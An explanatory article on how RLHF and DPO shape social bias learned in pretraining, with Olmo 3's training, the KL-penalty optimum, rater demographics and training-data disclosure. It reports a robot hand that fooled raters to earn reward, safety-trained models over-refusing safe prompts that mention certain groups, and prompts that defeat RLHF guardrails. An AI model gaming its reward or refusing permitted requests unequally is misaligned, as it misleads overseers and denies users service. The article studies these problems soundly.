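# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety layer, and its limits against opaque training data

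## What pretraining leaves in a model and what guardrails are meant to do

A large language model continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Developers build these models in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, most of it from the web, and the result is the base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The best-known post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that score highly under a second model, itself trained to predict human preferences. Companies use RLHF and related methods to make models more helpful, and also as a guardrail, meaning any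 measure added after pretraining to suppress unwanted output.

Pretraining text contains prejudices as well as facts, and outsiders can rarely inspect it. Researchers have therefore studied whether guardrails remove a learned prejudice from a model or only hide it, and their results do not all agree.

### One model from raw text to product

Most companies describe their training only in outline. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, documents a family of models whose data, code and intermediate versions are all public.

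The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Programs removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages and other unsuitable text, which left about 39 billion. Removing duplicates reduced these to 9.7 billion. The team drew a final mixture of 3.87 billion documents, or 5.93 trillion tokens, from this pool and from academic papers, code and mathematics. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the mixture. Pretraining on it set the model's weights, the 7 billion or 32 billion numbers (depending on the version) that determine its predictions. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material such as mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents. Building the base model took more than 90% of all the computing.

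A base model doesn't reliably answer questions and may well continue one with more questions, because web pages often do. To correct this, the team first used supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers. It used about 2.15 million prompts for Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version. It then trained the model on preferences, using about 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. A last round of reinforcement learning covered chat, mathematics and code.

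Little of the feedback came directly from humans, so human preferences reached the model mostly through other companies' models. For many of the preference pairs, the team gave the same prompt to a large and a small model from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and counted the large model's answer as the better one. For others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

The team mixed refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, into the other stages rather than giving it a separate one. Three safety datasets supplied about 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and 10% of the preference prompts. On the team's own safety tests, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 89.5 after fine-tuning, 89.9 after preference training and 87.6 at the end, so the later stages produced no net gain. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on another fully open model, lists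 the same sequence of stages.

Developers who turn a model into a product usually add a system prompt and a content filter, neither of which changes the weights, unlike every step so far. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's message. A content filter is a separate program that checks the model's input or output. The Allen Institute (Ai2) built a filter named WildGuard and tested it with existing models, replacing the answer with a refusal whenever the filter detected a harmful prompt or response. OpenAI runs a moderation system over text from its Playground, a testing site for developers, and acknowledges in *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* that the system sometimes flags safe text.

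Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that fine-tuning and RLHF alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, and that the base model was never neutral, so RLHF is not the kind of filter people often picture. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The weights themselves also produce refusals, which outside groups have reduced by further training or by editing the weights, while largely preserving the model's other abilities. With a closed model, outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal came from the weights or from a separate filter.

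### How predicting text produces a bias

Pronoun counts from the training corpus of ELMo, an early language model, show the mechanism. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that male pronouns occurred 170,000 times alongside stereotypically male occupations, and female pronouns 33,000 times. Alongside stereotypically female occupations, the counts were 81,000 and 36,000. Male pronouns therefore made up 84% of the first group and 69% of the second. They were the majority even alongside stereotypically female occupations because the corpus as a whole has more than three male pronouns for every female one.

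Now take a crude model that sees only a stereotypically male occupation and must guess the pronoun. Pretraining charges a model the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to bring the average charge down. If the model gives male pronouns a probability *p*, the average charge is

−0.84 ln *p* − 0.16 ln(1 − *p*).

This loss is lowest at *p* = 0.84, where it is about 0.44, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Training therefore moves the model away from the impartial guess and toward probabilities with the same skew as the counts.

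Real models predict from the whole passage, so their probabilities are not simple shares of word counts, but they still correlate with those counts. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two small open models with samples of their own pretraining text. Where a stereotyped pair of words occurred together more often in the corpus, the model also tended to give the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. This correlation was absent before training and appeared early in it. A model's associations may also contradict its corpus, and *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) checks for this in a model trained on hospital notes. It classes a finding as a reflection if the difference between two patient groups has the same sign in the model as in the notes, and as a contradiction if the signs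 differ.

Gender bias in a model is easy to detect. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that gives the model the words "accountant is", separately adds up the next-word probabilities of eleven male words and eleven female words, and rescales the two sums to total one. *Bias and limitations*, a page in Hugging Face's online course, gives a more direct demonstration with BERT, an older model. BERT's five most likely words for a man's job were lawyer, carpenter, doctor, waiter and mechanic. For a woman's job, they were nurse, waitress, teacher, maid and prostitute. BERT showed this bias even though it was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books rather than an indiscriminate web scrape. The course warns that fine-tuning a model on one's own data will not make the bias disappear. It offers no experiment to support this claim, though experiments can test it.

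### What counts as bias

"Bias" can mean several things, and each needs its own test. Most of the research concerns unequal treatment of groups, where a model gives different results for people who differ only in gender, race, disability or a similar trait. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) calls bias against demographic groups a long-standing focus of the field. The natural way to test for it is to change the group, hold everything else fixed and compare the results.

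A political or value lean is harder to measure because people disagree about what counts as neutral. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide that scores how closely a person's answers match each party's positions. The models tested were closer to left-leaning parties, especially the larger models, and the results changed with the language of the questions. These scores compare a model only with the parties of one country at one election.

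Cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement, can be measured against a right answer. One example is sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user hints at a wrong one. *CogBias* (2026) pairs a neutral version of a problem with one that contains a misleading cue, and builds the pairs so that a program can work out the correct answer. A guardrail that works against one of these biases may have no effect on the others.

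Bias also differs from harmful content. A reader can recognise a slur or a recipe for a poison in a single output, but unequal treatment is usually a difference between outputs. A polite letter rejecting a job applicant looks harmless, and it is unfair only if the same application under another name would have succeeded. A filter like WildGuard judges one prompt or response at a time, so it cannot make that comparison. Neither can preference training when the two answers being compared concern the same applicant. Exler and colleagues make the related point that fact-checking can catch an invented fact but not a political lean. The categories overlap, though, since a crude stereotype is both biased and harmful, and a filter can stop it.

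A model shows overt bias when it is asked about a named group, and covert bias when the group is only implied. Asking a model to describe Black Americans tests for overt bias. To test for covert bias, a researcher can submit the same remark in African American English (AAE) and in Standard American English (SAE) and ask what job the speaker probably has. Developers can easily write safety examples about named groups, but to write examples for covert bias they must first think of the cue that implies the group.

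### Three ways training data can be opaque

Developers may not disclose their training data. *StereoTales* (2026) examined stereotypes in the output of 23 models in ten languages, and whether a language's share of the training text made a difference. Because the training mixtures were unknown, it used each language's share of Common Crawl as a stand-in. How much developers disclose varies, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026) audits 41 model releases on 24 points of disclosure about pretraining.

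Training data can also be public but too large for people to inspect. A person who spent one second on each document in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture would need more than 120 years. Developers use programs instead, and those that Ettinger and colleagues describe sort web pages by features such as language, topic and quality. This sorting can miss stereotypes, which can appear in well-written pages on any topic.

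Finally, the data may be causally untraceable, meaning that nobody can say which part of it produced a given behaviour. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Leaving out text from the discussion site Reddit brought gender scores closer to even on both bias tests, but moved race scores in opposite directions. On one test, a model trained on a three-to-one blend of two corpora scored as more stereotyped than models trained on either corpus alone. They also compared ten training runs with the same settings but different random seeds, which determine the arbitrary choices in training. Across these runs, the overall score on one test varied by about 4 percentage points, and the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19. Some of that spread is probably noise, since narrow categories contain few test sentences, but a developer trying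 to remove a bias by removing its source would have little evidence about which data to remove.

Disclosure removes only the first kind of opacity, and it doesn't always do that. Olmo 3's data is public, but many of the answers in its post-training data came from GPT-4.1 and Qwen models, whose pretraining data is not public.

### Four possible outcomes for a learned bias

Suppose a base model rates the same CV lower when the applicant's name is common among Black Americans. Post-training may remove that bias, suppress it (so that it is still present but kept out of ordinary answers), reverse it (so that the model now favours the group it used to rate lower), or leave it largely untouched. Each outcome would lead to different observations.

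| Outcome | Ordinary test of the finished model | Indirect prompts, or further training that weakens the guardrails | Measurements inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | No gap | No gap | The implied group no longer influences the rating |
| Suppressed | No gap | The old gap returns | The old association persists, cut off from ordinary answers |
| Reversed | A gap in the other direction | The new gap persists, or the old one returns from under it | Either a new association or the old one with a counterweight |
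| Untouched | The old gap | The old gap | Much the same as in the base model |

Ordinary tests cannot distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has been suppressed, so researchers often use indirect prompts or look inside models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) makes the general point that a model could encode a bias internally without acting on it. A model needs some information about social groups to make sense of text, so finding that information inside it proves little until researchers show that it changes the answers. Tests can also miss a reversed bias. If a test reports only the size of a gap and not its direction, a reversed bias will look unchanged.

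*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the neurons most associated with social bias in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model and followed them through eight published checkpoints of its post-training. Their distribution across the model's layers barely changed. This suggests that post-training did not remove the bias, but the measurement alone cannot show whether post-training suppressed the bias or left it untouched, because the model's answers can change while the location of the association stays the same.

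All of this assumes a base model to compare with. Many companies do not release one, and even a released base model may already show the influence of post-training. Alibaba used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the pretraining text for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it, and the Olmo team included instruction examples in the last stages of base training. One bias can also have two outcomes at once, for instance if post-training suppresses its overt form but leaves its covert form unchanged.

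There are several kinds of evidence. Theoretical work uses the training objective to derive how far RLHF can move a model from its starting point, and developers' documents show what they know or will admit about their data. Benchmarks measure overt bias and harmful output on fixed sets of questions, while indirect tests check for bias when no group is named. Audits examine the products people use, usually without access to the base model. In controlled experiments, researchers train models in different ways to find the stage at which a bias enters. They also measure internal states to look for associations that no longer appear in the output, and change the pretraining data to see whether prevention works better than later correction. Audits cover the largest commercial models but seldom reveal the causes of their results. Training experiments are better for identifying causes, though most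 use models far smaller than those on sale.

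## Theory: how RLHF works and what it leaves of the base model

Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) credits Christiano and colleagues with popularising the standard version in 2017. OpenAI applied it to summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and two papers from 2022 used it to build general assistants. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues trained a model to be both helpful and harmless, and published the human comparisons they used. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues then optimised the same objective without reinforcement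 learning (*Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023).

Current pipelines can combine these methods. Olmo 3, for example, was trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning. AI models also now make some of the comparisons that humans used to make, a variant that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The mathematics is the same whether the comparisons come from humans or AI models.

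### From comparisons to a reward model

InstructGPT is a good example because OpenAI published the details of its training. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with these answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers, most of which came from the fine-tuned model. A single ranking of nine answers could supply 36 pairwise comparisons.

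The reward model learns from these pairs. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that the rater prefers either one. If one answer leads by one point, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by two points, 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice, the same kind of loss that pretraining uses. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding five points to every answer would not change the predictions, so OpenAI fixed the zero point by setting the average score of the contractors' own answers to zero.

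The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted those contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy. The reward model is therefore an imperfect summary of judgements that themselves vary between contractors. When contractors split evenly over a pair of answers, the best it can do is give both the same score.

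### The KL penalty and the optimum

In the last step, the language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it has seen, and a language model that chased the score alone could drift into text that scores well and reads badly. The KL penalty discourages this. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new probability and its starting probability. The average of these logarithms over the model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and positive otherwise. The whole objective is to maximise

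average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a large β gives the reward more weight, and a small β keeps the model close to the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues, like many others, use β for the weight on the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one. The starting model is usually the fine-tuned model rather than the raw base model, so it already includes any change from supervised fine-tuning.

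This objective has an exact solution. Take a single prompt, and write *p*₀(*y*) for the starting probability of an answer *y* and *p*(*y*) for its new probability. Multiplied by β, the objective is the average, over the model's answers, of

β*r*(*y*) − ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)).

Now define a third set of probabilities, *q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*, where *Z* is whatever number makes them add up to one. Substituting *q* turns the objective into ln *Z* minus the KL divergence of *p* from *q*. Training cannot change *Z*, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. The optimum is therefore

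*p*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*.

In words, the new probability is proportional to the old probability times the exponential of β times the reward. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes *Z* and leaves the odds:

*p*(A) / *p*(B) = *p*₀(A) / *p*₀(B) × e^(β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

At its optimum, RLHF multiplies the starting model's odds of one response over another by a factor that depends only on the difference in their rewards.

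### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a short story about a nurse, and the starting model makes the nurse a woman three times as often as a man, so the odds of the stereotyped story are 3 to 1. If β is 1 and the reward model scores that story two points lower than the alternative, the new odds are 3 × e^(−2), or about 0.41 to 1. The share of stories with a female nurse falls from 75% to 29%.

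If the reward model gives both stories the same score, the exponential is e^0 = 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 1. Equal scores are quite likely, since a rater who reads one well-written story about a female nurse and one about a male nurse has no obvious reason to reject either. The optimal policy keeps the starting model's preference wherever the raters' comparisons don't favor one answer over the other.

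The example also shows how training can reverse a bias. An even split requires a gap of exactly ln 3, or about 1.1 points, which raters who judge stories in pairs have no way to aim for. Any larger gap makes the formerly favoured answer the rarer one, as the two-point gap did.

Developers often give the reward much more weight than β = 1 does. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of Anthropic's published comparisons, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) trained models with a setting from Rafailov and colleagues that corresponds to β = 10. The table compares β = 1 with β = 10, assuming the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences exactly.

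| Raters who prefer the story with a male nurse | Points by which the other story trails | Odds of a female nurse, β = 1 | Odds of a female nurse, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.41 to 1 | about 6 to 1 billion |
| 55% | 0.2 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 45% | −0.2 | 3.7 to 1 | 22 to 1 |

With β = 10, a slight majority of raters against the stereotype is enough to overturn the starting odds, while a slight prejudice among raters makes the stereotype almost universal. Stronger training doesn't help when raters are evenly split, because the odds stay at 3 to 1 at either strength.

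InstructGPT's results fit this account. When instructed to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not significantly improve on Winogender or CrowS-Pairs, two tests of stereotyping. Raters can see an insult in a single answer, but they can't see a bias that only shows up across many answers. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI prioritized helpfulness over harmlessness when it collected the training comparisons.

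### How DPO reaches the same objective

DPO starts from the optimum and works backwards. Solving the formula for the reward gives

*r*(*y*) = (1/β) ln(*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)) + (1/β) ln *Z*.

If a model is optimal for some reward, anyone can therefore read that reward from how far training has moved each answer's probability. *Z* is impractical to compute, because it adds up every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and *Z* is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The loss for a comparison between a winning answer W and a losing answer L becomes

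−ln σ((1/β) [ln(*p*(W) / *p*₀(W)) − ln(*p*(L) / *p*₀(L))]),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Developers can lower this loss by ordinary training on a fixed set of comparisons. Each step makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, with the largest changes where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. The KL penalty has not gone away. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it is implicit in the starting model's probabilities.

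In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as the older method at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Some later studies found DPO worse. In theory, the choice between the two methods makes little difference to a bias that raters overlook. If raters split evenly over the two nurse stories, the DPO loss is lowest when training leaves the odds between them unchanged, as in RLHF.

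### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes an endpoint that training may never reach, because developers take a limited number of steps and often stop early to avoid overfitting to the reward model. If training stops short of that endpoint, the model keeps some of the bias that the optimum would have removed, but it also avoids some of the exaggeration in the table's last row.

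The formula also treats every prompt separately, but in a real model the same weights produce all the answers, so training on one prompt affects the answers to others. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could answer questions about code, which was also very rare in the data. Similarly, training a model not to insult a named group might make it treat that group better when dialect is the only sign of the group, but theory cannot predict how far such learning will spread.

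The reward model may favour one answer even when the raters are tied, and it must also score answers that nobody compared. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that current methods often learn correlations with human feedback instead of its causes. A reward model might, for example, learn to favour a subject that happened to come up in better-written answers. The reward model is usually a modified language model, and Christian and colleagues found that it can inherit values from its own pretraining. Raters compare answers that the language model itself wrote, so its habits partly determine which answers they can choose between.

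The odds formula is best used as a baseline. It describes what happens to a preference that the feedback never touches, but spillover or a faulty reward model can move the result in either direction.

### Why no answer reaches probability zero

Because the exponential of any finite number is positive, the optimum multiplies each starting probability by a positive number, so any answer that was possible before training remains possible afterwards. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, attribute the survival of harmful answers to the KL penalty, which penalizes the new model for departing from the old model's distribution of answers.

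Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use this to derive a limit on guardrails. They describe a model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text with weight α and a well-behaved source with weight 1 − α. RLHF lowers α, but a prompt can raise it again, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have produced it. If the two sources stay distinguishable however long the text grows, each additional sentence can multiply the odds of the ill-behaved source. Under this condition, they prove that for any α above zero, some prompt will bring out the unwanted behaviour. The prompt length that guarantees this grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the part of the length that depends on α.

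Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat, an RLHF-trained model from Meta. Nobody can extract the ill-behaved part of a real model, so as a stand-in they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly. The chat model began to behave badly after a few sentences, about as soon as the theory predicted. The measured difference between good and bad behaviour was about five times as large in the chat model as in the pretrained one. They conjecture that RLHF may therefore make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

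The proof assumes a clean split into two sources and a true score for how well each sentence behaves, but real behaviour is often more ambiguous. The theory also allows for some defences. Making a better-aligned model misbehave takes a longer prompt, so capping prompt length could in principle protect it. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and make further refusals more likely.

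A tiny probability may not matter if the answer would only come up by accident. At odds of 6 to 1 billion, a user would have to ask for the nurse story about 160 million times to expect one with a female nurse. The software that picks tokens can also discard very unlikely ones, so such an answer might never appear. But a low probability doesn't protect against someone who chooses the prompt to change the odds, which is the case Wolf and colleagues analyse.

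Social bias is mostly a different problem, because it appears in common answers. A model that gives a stereotyped answer 75% of the time does so without any unusual prompt, so the lower limit on its probabilities is irrelevant. But the mixture argument doesn't require bad intent, so an innocent cue such as a dialect might also raise the weight of text that the guardrails had made rare. Experiments would have to show whether this happens.

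### How the KL penalty carries bias forward

The bias in the nurse example survived because the raters were indifferent. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty can distort the result even when raters have a preference and the reward model captures it perfectly. They define bias as a mismatch between how often people prefer an answer and how often the model gives it.

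With β = 1, the trained model's odds are the starting model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. Suppose 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, which is odds of 7 to 3, and the starting model chooses apples at odds of 3 to 1. The trained model then chooses apples at odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5% of the time. It would match the raters' 70% only if the starting model had even odds. A better reward model would not help, because the error comes from the starting model.

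The distortion grows as the starting model becomes more one-sided. If it favours apples by 99 to 1 and 70% of raters prefer oranges, the trained model still favours apples by about 42 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores one side, preference collapse. They sampled pairs of answers from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that the starting model very often gave nearly all the probability to one answer, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. Some of this imbalance may have little to do with opinion. The researchers suspect that differences in length explain part of it, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one.

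Dropping the penalty would not correct the distortion, because a model that maximised reward alone would always give the preferred answer, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but does not remove it, because the target itself is skewed. Xiao and colleagues instead replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the optimum matches the raters' shares. Used alone, this bonus made OPT-1.3B produce very poor text, since nothing held the model to ordinary language. A second version still relies on the starting model to keep the text normal, applying the bonus only to answers that are plausible under that model. On the researchers' own measure, this version reduced mismatch from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

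Matching the raters' preferences is also a questionable goal when some of those preferences are prejudiced. If 30% of raters prefer a stereotyped answer, a model that matches them perfectly will give that answer 30% of the time. Xiao and colleagues aim to represent a range of preferences faithfully, which is more appropriate for matters of taste, such as which fruit is best, than for matters of fairness, such as who deserves a job.

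### Who the raters are

In all these formulas, the reward represents the judgement of particular people. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors with a screening test, partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the result mostly reflects the preferences of these contractors and the researchers themselves, not human values in general. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI selected raters who agreed with its researchers, which builds the researchers' views into the data. About half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi, and about half were aged 25 to 34. At Anthropic, 68% of raters were white. The raters for OpenAI's earlier work on summaries were more likely to be white and American, according to a voluntary survey that 21 of them answered.

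There is some evidence that the choice of individuals matters less than these figures suggest. OpenAI hired other contractors who had produced none of the training data and had taken no screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. However, they came from the same vendors, and raters who prefer InstructGPT overall may still disagree about sensitive answers. The pool of possible raters has also grown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that by January 2024 ChatGPT users in 193 countries could give feedback, but this does not show whose feedback a company uses or how it weighs that feedback.

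Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) doubt in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that recruiting raters from more countries would solve the problem. Paid raters have a reason to choose what they think their employers want, and those employers are largely American or at least Western. The reward in the odds formula could therefore still be uniform even if the workforce were diverse.

### What the comparisons contain

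Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Bai and colleagues published in 2022, lets outsiders see the answers raters chose between. Researchers have used it to train more than 200 models. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and picked the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two. Anthropic chose not to define harm for them so that it would collect a wider range of examples.

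Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred answers in the harmless part and sorted them into three groups. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, such as by producing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were preferred because the alternative was worse. The auditors sorted the answers themselves and read each conversation once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but misjudgements are unlikely to explain such a low share of acceptable answers.

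They then trained three older models, chosen because they had no previous safety training, on different versions of the data. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 Large refused almost nothing. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% of those that mentioned "young" and 20% of those that mentioned "older".

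The likely cause is that models learned to associate some groups with refusal, because words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset, while "young" and "American" were more common in the helpful part. When the auditors removed every prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms, GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23%. But its refusals of unsafe prompts also fell, from 61% to 49%, which suggests that some of the change came from having less safety data. In Pythia, another of the three models, refusals of safe prompts did not fall. The auditors counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also catch confused answers. Even so, the experiment shows that safety training can itself cause unequal treatment, in addition to any that a model learned in pretraining.

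Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object to the method, in which raters choose the less harmful answer even if both are harmful. The method is partly defensible because RLHF uses only differences between rewards, so a choice between two bad answers still moves probability away from the worse one. Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model improves. This defence is weaker if developers also train the model to imitate the preferred answers. Chehbouni and colleagues did this in the fine-tuning stage before DPO, as is usual, and about four in ten of the preferred answers in the harmless part of the data were harmful.

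Another objection is that "helpful" and "harmless" are too vague to guide raters, so each applies a private standard. InstructGPT's raters, who had detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions, usually agreed with one another, so their ratings were at least not purely random. But raters who agree can share a prejudice, so agreement does not make their standard fair. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that feedback training has improved language models in various ways, but claim that it cannot secure safety or ethical behaviour by itself.

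Casper and colleagues take a similar position, but separate problems that better practice could fix from fundamental ones, which would require a method other than RLHF. They consider biased and unrepresentative raters fixable. One fundamental problem is that people cannot reliably judge difficult work. In one study they cite, raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

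Overlooked social bias resembles another problem they list as fixable, which is that raters may not see everything they need to judge. In their example, raters watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on a flat image this looked the same as reaching for it. A rater who sees only two nurse stories has a similarly restricted view. Developers who suspected a bias could show raters whole batches of stories, or the same job application under two names, to give the reward model a difference to learn from.

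## Documents: what is known about the training data

Developers can show raters a hidden bias only if they already suspect it, and they may come to suspect it by studying the training data. Bender, Gebru and colleagues criticize the push for ever larger language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that developers who collect more text than they can document don't know which groups the text disparages or leaves out, and so cannot try to correct for it. They also consider tests of the finished model only a partial remedy, because testers must first choose which groups and stereotypes to look for. They recommend that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect no more text than they can document.

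The theory of RLHF supports part of this argument, since a preference that the feedback never addresses tends to survive. But the argument is about what developers know, and a company could study its data closely and publish nothing. Outsiders must rely on what companies publish, voluntarily or because the law requires it, and on the few corpora that anyone can download.

### Voluntary disclosure

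The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, regularly compares how much AI companies disclose about their models. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets one point per indicator for disclosing a particular fact about how it built its main model, how the model performs or how people use it. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and companies could then contest their scores.

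Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, such as its largest public datasets and licensed sources. Companies averaged 31% on these. Another five cover the data's size, language mix and subject mix, whether any third party has access to it, and whether an outsider could replicate it from the description. Companies averaged 15% on these, and eight scored zero. IBM earned all 17 points available across the two groups, Google four, Anthropic three and OpenAI one. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none.

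The average total score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect a harder test, since only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. But companies have scored poorly on transparency about training data in all three editions, according to the project's website.

Wan and colleagues say companies withhold their data sources partly because of copyright lawsuits. IBM's full marks show that a company can disclose everything the Index covers about its data, although one with riskier sources would have more to lose by doing so. Even full marks reveal little about bias, because no indicator covers dialects, political viewpoints or how the text describes different groups.

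### The European Union's public summary

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that place a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Enforcement began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers three weeks after enforcement began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

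Companies must use a six-page template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents as a minimal baseline. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the template's three parts. The first covers the provider, the model, and the kinds and rough amounts of data. The second lists the data sources, including public and private datasets, crawled websites, users' data and AI-generated text. The third covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. The main purpose is to help people enforce their rights, especially in copyright and data protection.

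OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows how little a completed template can reveal. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest of three size bands, more than 10 trillion tokens. It named one dataset, Common Crawl, but did not say which of the archive's many releases it had used. Under the heading for the most relevant domain names, it listed only types of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and region-specific portals. It described the data as multilingual with strong English coverage, and mentioned quality and safety filters without giving their criteria.

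The most specific detail known about GPT-6 Astra's training data is that some of the synthetic data came from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Biases in the text those models wrote could pass to Astra.

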